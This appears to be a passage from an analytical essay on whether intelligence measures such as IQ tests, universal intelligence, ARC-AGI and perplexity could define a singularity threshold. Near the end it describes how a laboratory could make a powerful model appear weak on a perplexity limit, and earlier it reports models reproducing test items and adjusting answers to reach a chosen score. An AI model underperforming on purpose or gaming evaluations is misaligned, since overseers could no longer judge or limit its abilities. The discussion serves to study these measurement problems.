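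Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that correlations psychologists find in one population need not hold in a very different one. Among people, performance on series questions is closely related to general intelligence, but a toy program can answer such questions. Reading distorted letters was long difficult for machines, although it presumably has very little to do with general intelligence. Programmers could even write a machine that answers the hard questions and fails the easy ones. Machines also don't form a population with a meaningful average.

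### Choosing the questions that machines fail

Psychologists could respond by picking only questions that an average person can answer and the Perl program can't. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were certain that Detterman's colleagues could do this. But then programmers would improve the program, the psychologists would have to find new questions, and the cycle would repeat the next year.

Websites keep out automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, which are tasks that people find easy and current computers find hard, typically reading a row of deformed letters. When programmers crack one kind, websites switch to a harder one, until some very clever people struggle with it too. Nobody regards CAPTCHAs as intelligence tests, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that IQ questions selected because machines fail them would have the same defect. Such questions would separate people from that year's machines,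 but the selection would give no reason to think that they measured intelligence.

A definition of the singularity would fail if its threshold moved away whenever a machine came near it, because the definition would then make the event impossible.

However, the argument applies only to questions chosen after seeing which ones machines get wrong. Detterman could have chosen a broad set of questions in 2011, sealed it and opened it when a machine was ready. Kurzweil's bet has the same safeguard. A sealed set would stop the threshold from moving further away, but the problem of correlations would remain because the psychologists would still have validated their questions on people.

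### Thirty programs, and a switch between them

The Perl program was one of many that take intelligence tests. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about thirty such models, half of which had appeared since 2011. The oldest, from the 1960s, solved geometric puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" Spaun, a newer artificial brain with 2.5 million simulated neurons, could do some puzzles about as well as some people.

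Very few of the programs could take more than one kind of test, so high scores on thirty tests came from roughly thirty specialised programs. The programmers had usually built part or most of the solution into the program, which was easier the narrower the test was. Many of them were psychologists or cognitive scientists who wanted to find out how people solve such puzzles, so they weren't aiming for breadth.

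A varied test doesn't fully prevent this, because a programmer can put the specialists into one package, with a small program that identifies each kind of question and passes it to the right specialist. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the "big switch" approach. It would be much less work to build than Block's imaginary table of every possible conversation, since each specialist needs rules for only one kind of puzzle. Nine specialists could cover all nine types of question that Sanghi and Dowe found on ordinary IQ tests, and the package might then score well above 100, but it would be unable to answer a tenth type.

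Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend replacing fixed lists of questions with programs that generate new ones, using many different kinds of problem, and combining old kinds to make new ones. A big switch would then face problems that none of its specialists could solve. This is a better solution than a CAPTCHA because the examiners would choose problems for their diversity, whether or not machines currently fail them. But the test would lose much of the convenience of an IQ test, since people would have to take the new problems too before anyone knew the average score.

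Unlike a big switch, a person can learn the tenth type of question without a programmer's help, even though human brains may also contain specialists, with one part for faces and another for grammar. Detterman meant his stricter level to require this kind of learning.

### Language models take the tests

Language models come close to Detterman's stricter level because they learn from data instead of following rules written for each kind of question, although developers can still add practice puzzles to the data. The same model can also answer a vocabulary question, continue a series and write a letter, so the usual complaint that programs are narrow doesn't apply.

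Early scores were as lopsided as the Perl program's, but in the opposite direction. In March 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of the Wechsler scale, and it scored 155, according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal NetEase (网易). Yet it failed when he asked for the name of the father of Sebastian's children. He couldn't give it the non-verbal part because, he said, ChatGPT had no eyes, ears or hands.

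Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted more of the Wechsler scale for six models from 2024 that could also accept images, though they had to leave out the tasks that require drawing or handling blocks. Trained clinical psychologists marked the answers. On vocabulary, general knowledge and memory, the models mostly scored at or above the 98th percentile, meaning that they did better than at least 98% of people. On picture puzzles, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 145 on the verbal part and 81 on the picture part. The average of the two, 113, is what a fairly bright person might score, but it is far below the model's verbal score and far above its picture score.

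AI models have since become better at picture puzzles. The American journalist Maxim Lott runs TrackingAI, a site that gives more than thirty models the Mensa Norway test every week. The test is published and has 35 picture puzzles, which people get 25 minutes to solve. Some models receive the puzzles as pictures and others as descriptions in words. When Lott began in early 2024, one model got six puzzles right, about as many as it would have by guessing, and scored 64, which was more than the Perl program scored on its two worst tests. The best model, Claude 3, scored just above the human average.

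By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had solved all 35 puzzles seven times in a row. GPT-6 Astra worked from the pictures rather than from descriptions of them.

Familiarity could explain part of this rise, because the models learn from the internet and the puzzles are published there. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found evidence of such contamination in tests of 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions accurately, identify how the answers are scored, and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. The questionnaires were not IQ tests, but a model that has memorized an IQ question and its answer needs only to repeat the answer.

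TrackingAI therefore also uses a set of puzzles it has never published. OpenAI's o3 scored 20 points lower on these in 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The following year, GPT-5.6 became the first model to pass 130 on the unpublished set, as the Taiwanese news site ETtoday reports in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

| Model | Published test | Unpublished test |
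|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 136 | 116 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 145 | 136 |

The gap between the columns may reflect familiarity with published answers, a difference in difficulty, or both. But familiarity can't account for the scores in the second column, which rose by 20 points in a little over a year. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper on the Mensa Foundation's website, concludes that the evidence supports artificial "achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. That description fits a model that has practised on the same puzzles better than it fits one that outscores about 99% of people on unpublished puzzles.

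Results from ARC-AGI-2, another test of new visual puzzles, also weaken the suspicion that models only remember answers. Four teams scored more than 85% on its private puzzles in 2026, and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. But the teams were competing on this one kind of puzzle, so the results don't show whether a single system can solve every kind.

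Based on these scores, the date when machines reached an IQ of 100 depends on the test. They reached it in 2003 on Eysenck's questions, which had been reformatted by hand. They had reached it by 2023 on the verbal part of the Wechsler scale, by early 2024 on the Mensa Norway puzzles, and by 2025 on TrackingAI's unpublished puzzles. A requirement of 100 on every part of the Wechsler scale would have excluded all six models from 2024, and the parts with blocks and pencils would require a robot. Anyone can check these five conditions, but someone who had chosen one of the first four in advance to define the singularity would now have to accept that it has happened or change the definition.

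Test scores still don't predict other abilities in machines the way they do in people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two were successors of the models with perfect Mensa scores. An employer who knew only that an applicant had answered all 35 puzzles correctly would probably have expected better work.

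### Where the IQ scale runs out

TrackingAI converts a perfect Mensa Norway result to 151, and a single mistake lowers it to 148. People who take the test never see a score above 145, because its makers don't claim to distinguish between people beyond that point. So 151 is an extrapolation, and a model that improves after reaching it will still get the same score. A chart of the best scores from 2024 to 2026 would rise steeply and then go flat, even if the models kept improving.

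A harder test would only help for a while, because the IQ scale is unsuited to anything far above human level. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) traces the term to the psychologist William Stern in 1912, when it meant a child's mental age divided by the child's real age. Multiplying by 100 gives an IQ of 83 for a 12-year-old who performs like an average 10-year-old. This ratio makes no sense for machines, since a model that performed like an average 16-year-old one year after its release would have an IQ of 1,600.

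A modern IQ score shows how a person ranks within a group. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study that used the Wechsler scale, explains that the full score compares people with others their own age and doesn't measure absolute performance. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A machine has no age group, so somebody has to choose one. The same answers can earn a higher IQ when the machine is compared with 80-year-olds than when it is compared with 25-year-olds.

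If scores follow the usual bell curve all the way up, each IQ corresponds to a certain share of the world's 8.2 billion people:

| IQ | People who score at least this high | Number alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 | 4.1 billion |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
| 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 200 | 1 in 76 billion | probably none |

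The highest-ranking person alive would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 200 would occur once in a population more than nine times as large as the world's. One can extend the IQ curve to 300, which would be about one person in 10⁴⁰, but no examiner could ever find out which answers earn that score.

Even if IQ scores had no upper limit, they would only rank people, not measure how much more intelligent one is than another. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. A machine slightly better than the best human and one vastly better would both rank first. The scale therefore can't distinguish Chalmers's AI+ from his AI++, the difference that matters most to his argument.

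This definition would also miss a singularity that came through enhanced people, because test makers who updated their norms would reset the average score to 100.

Test writers have tried to measure higher IQs. Ronald Hoeflin's Mega Test has 48 very hard questions, and he estimates its ceiling at 190 or a little more, according to *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*. More than 150 members of high-IQ societies took it before the magazine *Omni* published it. A sample of that size is enough to show that members of the most selective societies do better than members of the others, but it can't establish what a one-in-a-billion performance looks like, because it will almost certainly contain nobody at that level.

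Others have kept the IQ scale but no longer compare machines with people who took the same test. A site called AI IQ, described in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), converts results from difficult AI benchmarks to IQ scores using what it calls "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". It also lowers the highest possible score on benchmarks that are easy or that models may have seen in training. These precautions are sensible for ranking models. But a threshold of, say, 160 on this scale would depend on curves that the site's makers drew, and they could change the date of the singularity by redrawing them.

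Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built the AIQ Benchmark, a test of 428 questions that go far beyond human limits, and scored models against one another. This gives machines the comparison group that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had said they lacked, although the group changes with every new model release. The results also confirm that what is hard for people may not be hard for machines. The models did roughly as well on questions about rare words as on questions about common ones. They did much better on algebra puzzles written in words than on picture puzzles that used the same mathematics.

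Some parts of the AIQ Benchmark measure how far a machine goes beyond the human test. The Wechsler memory tasks require people to remember at most eight or nine digits or letters, while the benchmark's sequences run to 1,600. A machine that repeats all 1,600 has a memory span more than 170 times as long as the longest sequence on the human test, and this comparison has a real unit, the number of digits or letters. But ordinary computers have been able to store and reproduce sequences that long for decades.

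## Measures of general ability and whether they can carry a threshold

The Perl program did well on IQ tests because its programmer knew what kinds of question to expect. A measure of general ability would have to include tasks that no programmer had prepared for. To define a singularity, the measure would also need a scale that extends beyond the most intelligent people, which IQ scores don't provide. Some researchers average an agent's success over every possible task. Others measure how much practice a system needs to learn a new task.

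### Success in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this into a formula. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with an observation and a number called the reward. In one example, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward when it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Chess, an exam or a job can also be described as environments.

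The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
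- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's universal intelligence.

Two games adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples show how the sum works. In both, the full reward is ½ on the first turn and halves every turn after that, so the total can't exceed 1. In the button game, the agent presses one of two buttons each turn and earns the full reward if it pressed the other one on the previous turn. An agent that always alternates misses the first reward and earns ¼ + ⅛ + ..., or ½ in total. In the slide game, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide and earn a sixteenth of the full reward. It can also climb the slide, which earns nothing, and then slide down on the next turn for the full reward. Resting forever earns 1/16 in total, while climbing at every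 opportunity earns ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., or ⅓.

Suppose that these were the only two environments, and that the shortest programs for them were 3 and 5 bits long. (Real programs would be longer.) The weights are then ⅛ and 1/32. Ignoring the turns they spend learning, four agents would score as follows:

| Agent | Button game (weight ⅛) | Slide game (weight 1/32) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
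| Never changes button, always rests | 0 | 1/16 | 0.002 |
| Slide specialist, never changes button | 0 | ⅓ | 0.010 |
| Remembers its last move but doesn't plan | ½ | 1/16 | 0.064 |
| Remembers and plans | ½ | ⅓ | 0.073 |

The specialist plays the more complex game perfectly but scores only about a sixth as much as an agent that plays that game badly and the simple one well. Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for the same reason. They rank it below a basic program that only keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward, because that program would get some reward in very many environments.

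The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who rejects it would need other weights, which can rank the agents differently.

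### A score that nobody can calculate

No general method can find the shortest program for an environment. Such a method would have to run every shorter program to see whether it does the same job, and some keep running with no way to tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they have offered a definition rather than a test.

Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence of digits is random if it has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, but nobody can check every possible pattern. Statisticians run many tests and accept that a sequence which passes them all may still have a hidden pattern. If statisticians defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed. The Perl program showed the same problem with IQ tests, so Legg and Hutter have a good reason to keep their definition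 separate from any particular test.

But checking whether a threshold has been passed also requires a test. Testers could run an agent in a sample of environments and estimate its score. Legg and Veness (2011) tried something of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called it "not straightforward".

The score also depends on the language in which the programs are written, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the language alters the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. Fifty extra bits hardly matter in a description a million bits long, but in the intelligence score every extra bit halves a weight, and the short programs account for most of the total. Suppose that another language needs 5 bits for the button game and 3 for the slide game. The slide specialist's score rises to 0.042, while the score of the agent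 that remembers but doesn't plan falls to 0.023. Changing the language can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents, whereas a change of units, such as from kilometres to miles, always preserves the order.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of language can change an agent's score. They imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates from it. They then choose a language in which this environment's program is so short that it receives nearly all the weight. In that language, the chosen policy scores as close as they like to the maximum, even if the policy is to do nothing. The best possible agent in one language can also score close to zero in another. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely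 subjective".

A defender can say that these languages are absurd, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. Both sides could also agree on an ordinary language before testing, which would make the claim checkable in principle. But nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural languages. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt failed because the calculation it relied on has no solution. Requiring the language to be close to a standard one only moves the disagreement to the choice of standard.

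### A scale with a top

V never exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. AIXI is Legg and Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but real agents could get closer and closer to its score.

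Leike and Hutter prove that a trivial program, a look-up table of AIXI's first moves, can also come as near to the top score as one likes if the table is long enough, because rewards in the distant future count for so little. The table is a version of Block's machine that stores actions instead of conversation. Nobody could work out what to put in it, so it doesn't threaten a practical test, but it shows that even this very general measure scores behaviour without regard to how a system produces it.

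Intelligence can't rise to infinity on Hutter's own scale, so a singularity in his strict sense can't happen there. His example is a world that contains only tic-tac-toe, where a player who never loses can't become more intelligent, however fast its computer runs. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no computer in our universe is likely to find it by searching every game to the end.

Hutter leaves open the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Near the top of the scale, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, as a split second decides a race, though he admits that the analogy is weak. He also thinks people are probably so far below the top that the climb would look like an explosion to them, but he can't rule out that they are already close to it. Legg and Hutter had been unsure how people compare even with existing learning programs, because human brains specialise in information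 from human senses.

Hutter concludes that this century may bring a technological explosion that deserves the name singularity, most likely in the form of a society of software agents on ever faster computers. Speed would certainly explode, but intelligence might not, and people outside would soon be unable to tell whether it had. Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion would then have happened. He suggests that the way forward, perhaps the only one, is to clarify what intelligence is, and he recommends universal intelligence as the definition. With an agreed language, "halfway between the average person and AIXI" would be a precise threshold, but nobody can calculate either endpoint.

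### Learning a new game as fast as a person

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) argued that skill alone does not measure intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data, and the result may reveal little about how the system would cope with something new. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning that a system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and experience to become skilled at a range of tasks that differ from those it has met. If two programs play a new board game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million, a test of skill would rate them equal, but Chollet would call the quick learner far more intelligent.

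Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor that four teams mastered in 2026, uses the same format. In March 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out what the cells represent, what the actions do and how to win (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A system gets 100% if it needs no more actions than that human baseline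 on every level.

This is much closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct answers is, because every action in an unfamiliar game is a piece of experience. It also has a threshold at human level, which AI systems reached within eight months. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third.

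ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says its tests measure the remaining gap and must advance as AI does. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, aimed at tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. This resembles the cycle of new CAPTCHAs, with a threshold that moves each time machines reach it. But ARC Prize is open about that, and it did fix one target in advance. The contest rules in its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set the goal at 85%, which four teams later passed.

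The results also depend heavily on the software around the model, which developers call a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a "provider adapter", the model also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. These are the ARC-AGI-3 scores that ARC Prize and Faisal give:

| Model | With provider adapter | With standard harness |
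|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra comes first in one column and Claude Fable 5.2 in the other, much as the two agents changed places when the programming language changed. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the harness. Either column is defensible. A person playing a game remembers earlier thoughts, so taking them away from a model seems unfair, but identical conditions make the models easier to compare. A threshold based on ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify the harness beforehand, since no model has reached the human baseline on the standard one.

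Harnesses also make it harder to tell which part of a system is learning. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns each game by writing confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts into files, without changing the model itself. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so the efficiency belongs to the model and harness together.

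The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game, whereas Chollet's definition also takes prior knowledge and earlier experience into account. Before its first move, a language model has learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and perhaps from thousands of other games, but the score does not adjust for this. People also bring a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution has built into them, and nobody knows how to measure their head start and a model's on the same scale.

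A comparison can change greatly depending on what is counted. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. For example, the program in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) searches for short rules that explain the grids and contains no neural network. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, while *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 each. A simple program can therefore solve some of the puzzles, but far fewer than 85%.

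Critics also doubt that one kind of puzzle can represent all skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure an aptitude for its own class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) questions, more narrowly, whether a system that solves a puzzle has acquired a rule it can reuse in closely related ones. The games of ARC-AGI-3 weaken the first objection because they require exploration and planning as well as pattern-finding, but learning a game in a few hundred moves is still very different from learning a trade.

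### A metric that measures confidence

One paper offers a number for the singularity itself. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, say that earlier writers had given only opinions, and present a metric to measure objectively how far its arrival has progressed. They list nine traits of intelligence, including learning, creativity and reasoning, and seven milestones, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess and Watson's on *Jeopardy!*

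Each trait starts at a probability of 50%. The researchers raise it with each relevant milestone using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Deep Blue, for example, raises "troubleshooting" to 85%, and later milestones raise it above 99.99%. Initiative in finding interesting problems stays at 50% because no milestone bears on it. The nine probabilities average 83.4%, and the paper concludes that general AI will come about with a probability of 83%.

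That number is a degree of confidence that general AI will arrive one day. It doesn't measure how far machines have progressed towards it, and no value would mean the singularity had happened. The inputs are also the researchers' own judgements, and since the list contains only successes, the result could hardly have gone down.

Averaging the nine figures is also a problem. If each were the probability that a machine will have a given trait, and the traits were independent, the chance of a machine having all nine would be the product, about 14%, not the average, 83%. The traits are surely not independent, so 14% isn't right either, but the gap between the two results comes entirely from the method of combining the same nine numbers.

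### What "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean

Advocates often predict machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. Such a ratio needs a scale with a true zero. Length has one, so a 20-kilometre road is twice as long as a 10-kilometre road, even when both are measured in miles. Celsius and Fahrenheit both put zero at an arbitrary point, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

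The universal intelligence scale has a zero, but its ratios are strange. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose a language in which an agent that acts at random scores ½. Since no score can exceed 1, even AIXI would then be less than twice as intelligent as the random agent. A machine could be a thousand times as intelligent as a person only if the person scored below 0.001, which is far worse than acting at random. One could set the zero at the random agent's score instead, but the ratios would then depend on that choice of zero.

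Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, gives meaningful ratios. A player who wins in 20 moves is twice as efficient as one who needs 40. But if the game can't be won in fewer than 15 moves, no machine can be even three times as efficient as the player who needs 40. Because of this limit, the count works well for a threshold at human level but hardly at all for one far above it.

Thorstad challenges the large ratios by working through an example. The best computer chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He argues that anyone who accepts it has to say what "intelligence" means here and explain why intelligence in that sense would bring the powers that people attribute to a superintelligence.

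The 33-million-fold increase in hardware between 1972 and 2022 did not produce a break in history. Anyone who uses hardware as the scale would therefore need an additional reason to count a further thousandfold increase as a break.

Thorstad's evidence also depends on a choice of scale. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. For chess and Go, the survey measures performance in Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade. Thorstad invites advocates to name a plausible measure that shows exponential improvement, and the odds of winning would qualify. Still, few people would say that a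 program with million-to-one odds against a club player is a million times as intelligent as the player.

### Chalmers's way round the problem

Chalmers tried to make his argument work without a measure of general intelligence. The argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at designing AI systems. If an increase in that skill brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with still more of it, the skill could explode. Other capacities that people care about, such as scientific ability, would also rise as long as they are correlated with it. Thorstad notes that the argument would work equally well with another term in place of "intelligence".

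Hutter mostly agrees, but thinks Chalmers has cleverly avoided the hard part, which is explaining what a society of extremely intelligent beings would be like and how anyone would recognise one.

Chalmers's move clearly makes the definition easier to check. The number of months a team needs to design a better chip has a true zero and meaningful ratios, and opponents can measure it with a calendar. But the claim that other capacities would follow depends on correlations that are uncertain even among people. Chalmers supports his argument with the example of Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person in design ability led to the computer. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

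The correlations look weaker still in the AI systems of late 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

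*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) is a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when models had to answer consistently over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests show the highest level a model can reach but not the lowest.

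A third measure, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which had beaten most people at learning new games. Two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other at least half the time, so 50% would be a reasonable threshold for human level in this kind of work.

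According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers see more unity in these abilities and think that the Riemann proof and success in ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same skills of acquiring goals, planning, remembering and exploring. That may be right, and the weak spots are shrinking quickly. But while the profile is so uneven, anyone who wants a single number has to decide how to combine the abilities. If the threshold applied to the best ability, calculators would have passed it long ago. If it applied to the worst, the singularity would not count as having happened until machines stopped misreading simple pictures, whatever else they had done by then. An average depends on how much weight each ability gets, which is the difficulty that Leike and Hutter found in universal intelligence.

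### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

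Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose it gave the four words that actually followed probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, and a model that assigned a probability of 1 to every word that followed would have a perplexity of 1.

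This scale has several strengths. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities and a fresh text can calculate it, it needs no judge, and it covers every subject that people write about. Programs that apply a few rules, as ELIZA did, would score very badly. But the result depends on the choice of text, and like universal intelligence, the scale has a limit that no system can pass. It also doesn't show where human ability lies, since an engineer may be excellent at designing chips but poor at guessing the next word of a legal contract.

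Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would encourage laboratories to use more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, which can make it a better programmer or mathematician without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep building more capable systems.

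A laboratory that wants to stay below a limit also has a reason to make a powerful model appear weak, which it could do by training the model to predict the chosen text a little worse. This is the reverse of the problem with the IQ test, where the Perl program's makers wanted a high score and the danger was that a simple program would appear intelligent.

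## Self-improvement as a feedback loop that can be measured

A definition of the singularity can describe a process in which progress in AI speeds up further progress in AI, without having to measure anyone's intelligence. Good's intelligence explosion was such a process, and Chalmers's argument requires only that skill at designing AI systems produce more of that skill. Economists have since expressed the process in equations, and AI companies could measure most of the terms.

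A feedback loop is not enough by itself, because almost every technology has one. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore distinguish three stronger conditions:

- AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost.
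- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power.
- An intelligence explosion happens when AI capabilities become infinite in finite time, which is stricter than what Good meant by the phrase.

The equations also allow an outcome that Good ruled out, in which AI does all the research and progress still slows down because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers' ability.

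### Doublings of software for each doubling of effort

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made whether such an explosion happens depend largely on one number, r. This is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Software efficiency here means how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level. Unlike intelligence, it has meaningful ratios. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency, or one every nine months.

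Suppose that AI has taken over all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes more work. If r is 2, it takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 71%, of the time. If r is ½, it takes four times as much work and therefore twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

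| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 8 years | 23 years | 11,600 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 17 months | 20 months | 57 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months | 4.2 months |
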